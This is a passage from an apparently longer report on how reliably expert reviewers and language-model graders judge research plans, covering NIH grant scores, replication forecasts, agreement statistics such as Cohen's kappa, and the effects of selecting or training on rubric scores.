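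*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. It kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant with more citations than the median was compared with one with fewer, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Only grants in roughly the best two percentiles stood out as more productive, and even among those with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

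These two analyses conflict less than they appear to, because one reports averages over many grants and the other measures how well a score picks out individual ones. Fang and colleagues' own figures imply that a score ten points worse went with about 96 fewer citations on average, which is a lot when half of the grants had fewer than 128. But citations vary so widely from grant to grant that a score is a poor guide to how many any single grant will produce. "There's a lot of scatter at every score," Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, told Science News in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

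Restriction of range accounts for much of the remaining difference. If scores and outcomes have a correlation of *r* across all applications, and selection shrinks the spread of the scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation among the selected applications is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Percentile ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the top fifth has one fifth of the full spread and *u* is 0.2. A moderate correlation of 0.4 across all applications would shrink to 0.08/0.92, or about 0.09, within the top fifth. Fang and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.0078, which also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

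The calculation shows that a tiny correlation among funded grants is compatible with useful judgement across all applications, but it doesn't show that the true figure is 0.4. The formula assumes that outcomes improve at a constant rate with scores and are equally scattered at every score, whereas in the 2015 analysis the link was steepest among the very best scores. Both analyses cover only funded grants, and nobody can check the figure directly because the applications that NIH rejected never produced the results that its money would have paid for.

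Fang and colleagues are nevertheless right that the decision funders face is how to choose among good applications. Someone with 200 competent plans from a research agent and the money to run ten has the same choice to make.

Citations are also a poor guide to whether a finding is true, because they measure how much attention a paper gets. A striking false finding can be cited for years before anyone repeats the experiment, while a careful study showing that a compound has no effect on liver cells may rarely be cited. Some of the link between scores and citations may also have come from funding rather than reviewers' insight. Fang and colleagues note that NIH often cut the budgets of grants it funded despite poor scores, which could have reduced their output. Neither analysis tested whether the funded research reached correct conclusions.

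### Forecasts of replication in cancer biology

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology came closer to measuring whether findings are true, because it set out to repeat experiments from prominent cancer papers, with methods published in advance. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to forecast the first six replications, all of which measured the effect of a treatment or a gene on tumours in mice. Forecasters received the original paper, the key figure and the replication plan. They had much more evidence than someone reading a research agent's untested idea, because each experiment had already worked once.

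On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and a 50% chance that the effect would be at least as large as the original. Five replications had reported results when Benjamin and colleagues published, and none met either criterion.

Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 75% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.75², or about 0.56, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts averaged 0.40 overall and 0.55 on statistical significance, where only 4% of them did better than always answering 50%. Either outcome for the sixth result would have left their overall average at 0.38 or above, still worse than always answering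 50%.

Researchers whose own work was close to a study forecast its significance slightly worse than the others did, although that difference could be chance. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Experts forecast significance better than trainees did, but not effect size. Researchers with more highly cited publication records did better, mainly because they were more pessimistic.

This is strong evidence of overconfidence but weak evidence about whether experts can tell good experiments from bad ones. All five results came out the same way, so a forecaster who answered 10% to everything would have scored very well without distinguishing between the studies. Only 6% of the invited experts took part. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier work in which economists' forecasts of replications correlated with the results but psychologists' forecasts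 did not.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false. Critics considered two of the five replications uninterpretable. In two, the effect was much smaller than in the original study but still distinguishable from zero when pooled with the original data. The experts may have been right about the biology and wrong about how easily another laboratory could repeat the work. That mistake would be more forgivable, but a plan can still fail because the work is hard to repeat.

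The finished project did not suggest that the early failures were a fluke. Rodgers and Collings (2021), in *What have we learned?*, concluded that preclinical cancer research is less reproducible than it should be. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, pointed out that the project does not show how often researchers wrongly abandon real effects. Studies of grant data have the same gap, because they also don't follow the ideas that experts turned down.

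### What experts can check and what they have to guess

The cancer forecasters had to predict an outcome, which is harder than spotting a missing control, an impossible quantity or a sample too small for the planned statistics. Despite their doubts, Fang and colleagues report general agreement that reviewers can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of that gap comes from the cut-off. To count as deserving funding, an application had to score below 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, so two reviewers who gave a poor one a 3 and a 4 counted as agreeing. The result shows that experts agree about which applications to reject, which is useful for screening, but not necessarily about how bad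 those applications are.

Judgements of method can be unreliable, however. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers followed the NIH rules of the time and gave separate scores for significance, innovation, approach (the methods), the investigator and the research environment. Every score except the investigator score needed at least ten reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, and significance needed 17 or more. The investigator score may have been more reliable because reviewers can count papers and past grants. Counting these makes scores consistent without making them valid, and a research agent's plan comes with no such record.

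Even an approach score requires the reviewer to find the faults, decide how much each one matters and guess whether the method will work. Experts ought to agree more often on a narrow question, such as whether the liver-cell plan includes solvent-only wells, because it removes most of the weighing and guessing. None of these studies tested that by planting known faults in applications and counting how many the reviewers caught. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured reviews but expect only small gains.

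Expert reviewers can only partly check whether a plan is feasible, and some plans that they examined in unusual detail have still failed for reasons nobody foresaw. The cancer replication project published its plans as Registered Reports, a format in which reviewers assess the methods before the work begins. The team planned replications for 29 papers and completed them for 18, according to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*. Of the other 11, two gave incomplete results because of unexpected difficulties at the bench, five were only partly finished for technical or methodological reasons, and four stopped before producing any results.

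Experts can only guess whether the hypothesis is true, and the cancer forecasts suggest that they may trust published findings too much.

### Using experts well

Reviewers' scores identify the strongest applications and the clearly weak ones, and they add information beyond the applicant's record. Reviewers also give reasons, so a researcher can correct a faulty plan before spending weeks on it. Even Fang and colleagues, who suggest choosing at random which of the top 20% of applications to fund, would rely on reviewers to find that 20%.

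Disagreement between reviewers can also be useful. A toxicologist may worry about dying cells while a statistician worries about the number of repeats, and both may be right. Averaging their scores hides these separate concerns. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging can also count against original ideas, which are less likely to get consistently high ratings. An evaluator should therefore keep the individual scores and comments along with the average.

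In August 2026, NIH proposed to stop releasing overall scores, which it called "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". Applicants and NIH staff would see only whether an application fell in the top 25%, in the next 25% or in the half that the panel didn't discuss. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications but can still show an important difference between the top and bottom of a group. The research supports both points. Broad bands are a fair way to report a noisy score, although an application near a boundary can still land on either side by chance.

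NIH also argues in *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) that written critiques and panel discussions are the most meaningful part of a review. They are probably the most useful part for improving a plan, but if Pier's results hold more widely, they are no more consistent than the scores.

The square-root limit from classical test theory also limits how closely a model grader can be expected to agree with expert reviewers. Using the NIH figures for the full range of applications, a grader that perfectly captured the experts' shared view would have a correlation of only √0.34, or about 0.58, with a single reviewer, and about 0.78 with the average of three. Imperfect agreement with one expert therefore does not necessarily mean the model is flawed. Two reviewers have a correlation of only 0.34 with each other, so agreeing with an expert more closely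 than a second expert does is a low standard for a model to meet.

Using more reviewers makes the standard more reliable, as long as they score the plans independently. Based on the NIH figures, reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes about six reviewers per plan. If the plans are all as promising as the applications in Forscher's study, it takes about 36.

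## Model graders as stand-ins for experts

A reliable score can take a dozen or more expert reviewers per plan, which is too expensive when an agent writes hundreds of plans. Evaluators therefore often use a language model as the grader, since it can apply a rubric to thousands of plans cheaply. This is reasonable only if the model's scores are close to those experts would give. Evaluators measure this agreement in several ways, and the same grader can do very well on one measure and poorly on another.

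### How an evaluator validates a model grader

The evaluator draws a sample of plans, removes anything that identifies who or what wrote them, and has both experts and the model grader mark them with the same rubric. The experts must not see the model's marks, because an expert who knows the model gave a plan 8 out of 10 may give a mark closer to 8. At least two experts should mark each plan independently, so that the evaluator can compare how much the model differs from the experts with how much the experts differ from each other.

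For items that a plan either meets or doesn't, the simplest measure is the share of items on which the model and the expert give the same mark. This raw agreement can be high by chance. If both graders pass nearly everything, they will usually agree even if neither has read the plan. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement to expect if each grader handed out the same number of passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

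Suppose an expert and a model each mark 100 rubric items from a set of liver-cell plans:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model passes** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Model fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 items, so *p*_o is 0.90. Each passes 90% of the items. Two random graders with the same habits would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes *p*_e 0.82. Kappa is then

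(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

Kappa, the lower number, is the fairer measure here. The expert found ten faults, and the model caught only five of them. A grader that passed every item without reading it would also agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

One drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common faults are. If each grader failed half of the 100 items and they still agreed on 90, *p*_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing a kappa from a batch of weak plans with one from a batch of strong plans is therefore risky. The table itself is the most useful thing an evaluator can publish, because it shows how many faults the grader missed and how many it found that the expert didn't.

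For marks on a scale, evaluators usually use a correlation instead, which can hide two common habits of graders. *Leniency* means giving marks that are too high overall. *Central tendency* means bunching marks around the middle of the scale. Suppose an expert gives four versions of the liver-cell plan 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the model gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1 because the model's marks rise in step with the expert's. But with a pass mark of 5, the expert passes two plans and the model passes all four. If the model bunches its marks further, to 6, 6, 7 and 7, it no longer separates the worst plan from the second worst.

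### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

The largest comparison of model graders with biologists covers hypotheses, which are only one part of a plan. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 121,640 preprints, 68% of them in biology and 20% in medicine. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. Each author received five clearly different proposals and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test the idea), probability of being true, and the author's willingness to adopt them.

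Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 got far enough to supply the 25,139 sets of ratings. The response rate was about 6%, but respondents closely resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. Participants had to pass a test of whether they understood the rating scales.

Three models then rated the ideas with the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. The models came closest on the probability that an idea was true. Showing a model a scientist's own ideas, so that it could imitate that scientist's outlook, usually helped a little, but it made o4-mini Deep Research worse at judging novelty.

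The models' ratings bunched in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, whereas the scientists routinely used both ends. Telling the models to give extreme scores where appropriate raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

The bunching hurt the models' results most when Bao and colleagues tested them on 5,000 pairs of ideas. The two ideas in each pair had received different ratings from the same scientist, and a model scored a point if it ranked them in the same order. In one version, the model rated each idea separately, and in the other it saw both ideas and chose the better one.

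| Grader | Method | Feasibility | Probability of being true | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate ratings | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct choice | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate ratings | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct choice | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate ratings | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct choice | 59% | 61% | 61% |

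Guessing would be right half the time. Most of the separate ratings did worse because the models often gave both ideas the same mark, and a tie counted as a mistake. A model that ties on 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest is right only 30% of the time. Direct choice rules out ties, which lifts every figure above 50%. But Bao and colleagues distrust the improvement because the models' choices shifted considerably when the ideas appeared in the opposite order or when the question was which idea was worse. An evaluator who uses direct choice should present each pair in both orders and count only the preferences that stay the same.

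A correlation of 0.35 is better than it looks. Nearly every idea was rated by only one scientist, so the ratings include that person's quirks. The best model agreed with a scientist about as well as NIH reviewers agree with each other (about 0.34), although judging a hypothesis of a sentence or two is very different from judging a grant application. All three models also date from 2025, and evaluators now have much stronger ones.

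The scientists also had biases. Each tended to rate ideas that resembled the hypotheses in their own paper as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas like their own, even after adjusting for those three ratings.

The authors may have rated ideas similar to their own more highly partly because of knowledge rather than vanity. They had already tested their own hypotheses, so they knew that a similar idea was feasible and often had evidence that it was true. That could justify the higher ratings for feasibility and probability. It less clearly justifies their greater willingness to adopt the idea, especially since they would have little use for a near copy of work they had already finished.

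Willingness to adopt an idea also depended much more on whether it seemed true than on whether it was new. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Probability carried even more weight in biology and medicine than in social science, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments. Scientists with more citations were less willing to adopt the models' ideas, although they did not rate their quality lower. An evaluator who wants a grader to copy experts has to choose which of their ratings to copy, because a grader that copies willingness to adopt will copy the experts' caution and professional habits as well as their scientific judgement.

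### A grader trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained a grader of their own from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. It gives each idea three numbers, for novelty, feasibility and probability. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which, as in the Elo system, the chance that a scientist prefers one idea to another depends only on the gap between the ideas' numbers. Training raises the preferred idea's number and lowers the other's, aiming for a wide gap when the scientist's ratings are far apart. This should discourage central tendency, because the training doesn't reward giving two ideas the same number.

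On ideas held back from training, the biology version matched the scientist's preference 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Three leading general-purpose reward models, which developers train to predict which AI outputs people prefer, scored between 47% and 55% on the full test set. The grader clearly learned something from scientists' ratings that the general models lacked.

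Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions as a human baseline. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed with that order 61% of the time. All three biology figures are higher, but the comparison favors the trained grader because its prompt included the scientist's own ideas. These provided information about that person's tastes that a conference reviewer doesn't have about another reviewer. The reviewers were also scoring whole papers, and most of the conferences were in computer science. o4-mini's direct choices, at 59% to 61%, were already close to the reviewers' rate of agreement, though they were unstable.

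A rough conversion puts these percentages on the same scale as the correlations. If two sets of marks are both bell-shaped and have a correlation of *r*, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

Agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, which is also the correlation between two NIH reviewers. The trained grader's 62% to 69% agreement corresponds to correlations of about 0.37 to 0.56.

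These are good results for a small model, and they suggest that a grader can learn a fair amount about what biologists like. But to use it on an agent's plans, the laboratory would have to decide whose ideas to put in the prompt, and a different choice of scientist could change the ranking. Bao and colleagues also didn't test whether the ideas the grader ranked higher were true.

### Concrete faults and overall merit

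Model graders do much better when the rubric's criteria are definite. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out and wrote up follow-up studies in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. The scientists who wrote the original papers proposed the research directions and set conditions for success, and GPT-6 Astra checked each submission against those conditions. The submissions were finished computational papers rather than plans for biology experiments, but the study is useful because it separates three kinds of judgement.

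To test the grader, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper, in random order. The scientists said whether each follow-up had met its goal, what its major weaknesses were, and whether it came near the original paper in quality or impact. Lee and colleagues then split the answers into individual points and checked whether any rubric item covered each point and, if so, whether the grader had reached the same verdict. The last column below is the product of the two results.

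| Question to the scientist | Points raised | Rubric covers the point | Same verdict, where covered | Covered with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the stated goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it near the original in quality or impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

Model graders and experts agree less as the question moves away from the stated conditions. One scientist complained that a follow-up summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The grader, assessing engagement with the literature, had rated the list of comparisons as substantive. A liver-cell plan could have the same fault if it cited five studies of similar compounds but never explained why X should behave like them. A grader can easily confirm that the citations are there, but it has to follow the argument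 to see that they don't support it.

The perfect result on the first question is limited evidence of agreement because the count includes only points that the scientists raised. It measures how often the grader shared their criticisms, but not how often it made criticisms they would have rejected. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and a grader that failed everything would share every criticism. However, the lower figures in the other two rows show that GPT-6 Astra was not failing everything.

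In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested protocol repair, a task closer to the wet lab. They planted one error in each of 2,000 biological protocols, for instance by deleting an essential step or making two steps contradict each other. They also collected 259 protocols with genuine errors from a student biology competition. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each repair with a reference correction and scored it 2 for a full repair, 1 for a partial one and 0 for a failure.

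Eight biologists checked the model graders by scoring 30% of the responses with the same rubrics. A pair of biologists scored each of these responses without knowing which system had produced it or what scores the model graders had given. The check also covered LabCompiler's other outputs, such as code for laboratory robots. On every kind of task, the biologists' average score was within two percentage points of the model graders' average.

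Judging a repair is much easier than judging a plan, because the grader has a correct version and mainly has to check whether one known fault is gone. It doesn't have to decide whether the experiment is worth doing or which weaknesses are more serious. The good result therefore supports using model graders for concrete rubric items, such as whether a plan includes solvent-only wells, but provides little evidence about how well they give an overall mark out of 10.

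### Averages and single plans

A small gap between the experts' average and a model's is also limited evidence that they agree on individual repairs. If experts accept 50 of 100 repairs and a model accepts only the other 50, the averages match exactly even though the two disagree about every repair, and kappa is −1. Nothing suggests that this extreme case happened with LabCompiler, but Li and colleagues report only the gaps between averages. Those gaps rule out general leniency or severity but don't show how often the models misjudged individual repairs.

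Averages may be enough for comparing systems. Without its memory of earlier repairs, LabCompiler scored 46.9 out of 100 on the planted errors, while the language model it was built on scored 35.9 when used alone. Grading errors of under two points cannot plausibly explain that 11-point difference. But LabCompiler led the best of the other language models by only 1.5 points, about the size of the gaps between experts and graders. That lead is real if the graders' errors affected both systems equally, but an average across all systems cannot show whether they did.

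Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used model graders to assess experimental planning in simulated chemistry. An agent had five rounds of experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms governed a reaction, and it chose the starting concentrations for each round. Two models scored the agent's written reasoning from 0 to 2 on four steps, including designing an experiment to separate the remaining mechanisms and predicting what each mechanism would produce.

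Two researchers with chemistry expertise then marked 60 pieces of reasoning on those two steps without seeing the models' marks. Their marks supported the model graders on prediction and, less consistently, on experimental design, the step closest to writing a plan. This fits the contrast between concrete items and overall merit, because a prediction is either specific or vague, but how good a design is depends on what else the agent could have tried.

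Kuroki and colleagues scored each agent by its mean mark over 120 pieces of reasoning, which averages out much of the grader's random error. If the error on one piece has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the errors are independent, the error in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.6/√120, or about 0.05 points. A grader that is too inconsistent to judge a single plan can therefore still rank ten agents fairly well.

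Averaging marks reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. If a grader favours long answers and one agent always writes at length, all 120 of that agent's marks will be too high, and so will their mean. An accurate average is also not enough for a laboratory with 200 plans from one agent. It needs a trustworthy mark for each plan, which requires evidence that the grader is accurate on individual plans.

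### Repeated marks and self-grading

A grader should also give the same grade when it marks the same work again. Lee and colleagues had two models each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On individual rubric items, however, Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent, repeating its mark on 93% to 95% of them, compared with 88% to 90% for GPT-6 Astra.

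This happened because a submission had to meet every relevant item to pass, so a different mark on one decisive item could change the overall grade. Claude's inconsistent marks seem to have been on decisive items more often. An evaluator whose rubric has compulsory items should therefore check how stable the final verdict is, since the stability of the separate marks can be misleading. Taking a majority vote over several runs also helps, and Lee and colleagues did this for their main results. But it won't correct an error that the grader makes in every run, such as missing a fault because it never takes the dye into account.

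Another risk arises when a model grades its own work. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a benchmark in which models plan the experiments for 300 published machine learning methods. GPT-5.2 marks each plan out of 30 against the experiments in the original paper. It gives a section zero for a fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset, which is a sensible use of compulsory items.

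GPT-5.2 was also one of the seven models tested. When the models planned without web search, it came second with 18.22 points, just behind Claude 4.5 Sonnet (18.62) and well ahead of the third model (15.62). It came first when the models used the researchers' structured workflow. A grader could easily give higher scores to plans like its own, though GPT-5.2 may have deserved these rankings.

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra was the grader and also had the best results, so it may have favored its own work. The scientists who checked its grading saw only papers from three other models, so their answers can't show whether it graded its own papers too generously. Kuroki and colleagues addressed this problem by using two graders. When one of them had written the reasoning being graded, they counted only the other's score.

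Using a different model as grader may not make the grading independent, because models from different companies learn from similar text. Bao and colleagues warn that agreement between grader models and the models they grade may reflect shared assumptions more than shared standards. In their study, models from the same company did not produce noticeably more similar ideas than models from different companies, which suggests that using another company's model as grader adds little independence.

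### Revising a rubric until agreement is high

Rubrics rarely work well on the first attempt. When a model and an expert disagree, the cause is often a vaguely worded item, so it is sensible to reword it and try again. But if the evaluator stops as soon as agreement passes a chosen threshold, the final agreement figure is not a reliable measure of the grader's accuracy.

Imagine that a grader's true agreement with experts is 75%, that rewording the rubric makes no difference, and that the evaluator tests each version on 40 plans and stops at 80% agreement. Any one version reaches 32 out of 40 by luck with a probability of about 0.30. If the results for different versions were independent, the chance that at least one of five would pass is

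1 − 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Reusing the same 40 plans makes the results less independent, so the real chance would be lower, but the evaluator would still publish a figure of at least 80% for a grader whose agreement had been 75% all along. If the revisions do make a difference, some may fit the peculiarities of those 40 plans and not help the grader with other plans.

SCOPE used a loop of this kind to build its benchmark tasks. One model extracted each task from a published paper, and a second model scored the extraction out of 50. Extractions that scored below 35 went back for revision, and only those that reached 35 entered the benchmark. The loop probably improved the tasks, since the second model's report listed missing details and errors. But all 300 tasks would meet the threshold however poor the second model's judgement was, so their scores are not evidence of their quality.

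A fresh sample solves the problem in both cases. For a rubric, the evaluator fixes the wording, the prompt and the grading model, has experts mark a new set of plans once, and reports whatever agreement results. If agreement is around 80%, about 60 plans give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 250 give a margin of 5. The new plans should include topics and agents not used in the revisions, because a rubric tuned on liver-cell plans may work badly for experiments on living animals. The evaluator needs another fresh sample when the grading model is updated.

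### Errors that graders inherit from experts

All these comparisons treat the expert's mark as the right answer, so a grader can do well by making the same mistakes as experts. For example, the cancer researchers who forecast replications were far too optimistic, and a model that made the same forecasts would have been equally wrong but received a perfect score for agreement.

Suppose a grader's marks have a correlation of 0.8 with experts' marks, and the experts' marks have a correlation of 0.3 with what later happens in the laboratory. If the grader tracks the outcome only through what it shares with the experts, its own correlation with the outcome is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Without that assumption, the two figures fix only a range:

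0.24 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.3²)) = 0.24 ± 0.57,

or from −0.33 to 0.81. Even very good agreement with experts is therefore compatible with a grader that predicts results far better than they do, and with one whose favourite plans do worse than average.

Scoring a grader by its agreement with experts also penalizes it for being right when the expert is wrong. If a model fails a liver-cell plan because X might absorb the dye's light, and the expert didn't think of that, the disagreement is counted as the model's error. This will matter more as models improve, since a grader better than the experts would score lower than one that copied them. Evaluators should have a second group of experts review the disagreements and both sides' reasons before deciding who was wrong.

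Training a grader on experts' marks passes on their errors more directly. Bao and colleagues trained their grader on marks from scientists who rated ideas like their own higher for feasibility and probability, so it probably learned some of that preference. This bias would affect every plan that a laboratory put through the grader, whereas one biased reviewer affects only a few plans, and the members of a human panel at least have different biases.

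Evaluators can test whether a grader detects design faults without relying on anyone's opinion. They plant faults in plans, as Li and colleagues did in their altered protocols, and count how many of the grader's scores drop. They can't use a similar method to test whether the grader can tell if a hypothesis is true, because only the experiment can settle that.

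## What happens when plans are selected or trained on the score

A laboratory may run only the highest-scoring of 100 plans, and a developer may train a model to write plans that score higher. Both uses require a more reliable score than comparing two agents does, because both favour plans that the grader overrates.

### Choosing the best-scored plan

Suppose a score correlates at 0.3 with a plan's true quality, meaning whatever the laboratory wants in the plans it chooses. The laboratory can still use this weak score to compare agents, because averaging over many plans removes most of the random error.

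When a laboratory picks a single plan, the errors no longer average out. If score and quality both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of *r*, the best-scored of *n* plans has

expected quality = *r* × (expected maximum of *n* random draws),

with quality measured in standard deviations above the average plan. For 100 plans the expected maximum is about 2.5. A correlation of 0.3 therefore gives an expected quality of about 0.75, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.25.

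| Plans scored | Expected top score | Expected quality, *r* = 0.1 | Expected quality, *r* = 0.3 | Expected quality, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.93 |

At a correlation of 0.3, most of the top plan's lead comes from error in the score, and the plan is worse than average about 22% of the time. At 0.1, it is worse than average about 40% of the time.

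Writing more plans is a poor substitute for a more accurate score. A laboratory whose score has a correlation of 0.3 would need about 1,400 plans to do as well as it would with 100 plans and a correlation of 0.4. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) applied the same kind of model to drug discovery and found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in screening efficiency.

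The calculation assumes that the plans are independent draws and that the score predicts quality as well among the top plans as among ordinary ones. The second assumption could easily fail. Suppose five of 100 liver-cell plans contain a persuasive but irrelevant paragraph that raises their scores by three standard deviations. One of those five will almost always score highest, so the laboratory is in effect choosing from five plans instead of 100. Even if those five are as good as the rest on average, the expected quality of the winner falls from 0.75 to about 0.35.

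Trivial details of the grading can also change which candidate wins. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing only the order of the possible scores in the rubric produced a different top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. The tasks were not biology plans, but any laboratory that picks the top-scoring plan should check for the same problem.

Running a shortlist is safer. With a correlation of 0.3, the best of the ten top-scored plans has an expected quality of about 2.0, but the laboratory has to run all ten to identify it.

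### Training a model on rubric scores

Training repeats this kind of selection many times. The model writes several plans for the same goal, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write plans like the ones that scored well. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, without carrying out any of the plans.

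A language model first extracted a research goal, a reference solution and 15 rubric items from each published paper. The goal described the problem and constraints that the researchers had faced. A second model cut the items to ten. The largest set of goals came from 6,872 machine learning papers, and other sets came from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative fields.

The model in training, Qwen-3-30B, was given only the goal and wrote eight plans. The grader, a copy of the same model frozen before training, was also given the rubric and the reference solution. Goel and colleagues reasoned that checking a plan against this extra information is easier than writing one, so a model can usefully grade plans from a later version of itself.

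For each rubric item, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part had to meet the whole criterion, give specific details, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. An item counted as satisfied only if the grader found no violation of any guideline. The reward was

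reward = (satisfied items / all items) − penalty,

where the penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required formatting, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfied seven of ten items thus earned 0.7 within the limit and −0.3 above it. The limit did not apply to the model's reasoning before it wrote the plan.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained and the original model for 100 machine learning goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and gave its plans an average mark of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

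| Question to the experts | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric training can produce plans that experts like, even when those experts had no part in the training. But the answers about research outcomes are forecasts, since nobody ran the plans. The low marks for feasibility would matter more in biology. A machine learning researcher can often drop or repeat a step with little effort, whereas an unnecessary arm of a liver-cell experiment uses up plates, cells and days of work.

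Model graders varied in how well they agreed with these experts on which plan was better overall. GPT-5-Thinking had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 with the experts' majority view, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.27 and Claude 4 Sonnet had 0.08. The models were much stricter than the experts on individual rubric items. They rejected at least 89% of the items that experts rejected but accepted only 22% to 49% of those that experts accepted. The models also agreed only moderately with each other on whether a plan satisfied an item, with pairwise kappas of about 0.37 to 0.42.

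The medical plans are the closest to wet-lab biology, and only models scored them. All three graders gave higher rubric scores to the model trained on medical goals than to the original: Claude's average rose from 38.8% to 43.5% of items, Gemini's from 50.6% to 54.4%, and GPT-5's from 29.3% to 37.0%. But when they compared whole plans, Claude preferred the trained model's plan in only 28.5% of pairs, while GPT-5 preferred it in 60.7% and Gemini in 69.1%. Medical experts might agree with Claude or with the other two graders, so the 70% preference in machine learning doesn't establish that the training improved plans in medicine.

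Goel and colleagues argue that expert preference is a useful proxy when the AI assists human scientists, who can refine a plan and remove unnecessary steps before acting on it. They also argue that a training score can be imperfect as long as raising it tends to improve the plans. These arguments are reasonable for a researcher who wants a first draft and has time to read it, but weaker for an automated pipeline that writes hundreds of plans and sends the highest-scoring one to a robot. Even a careful reader will find an unnecessary step more easily than a missing one.

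### When the score keeps rising

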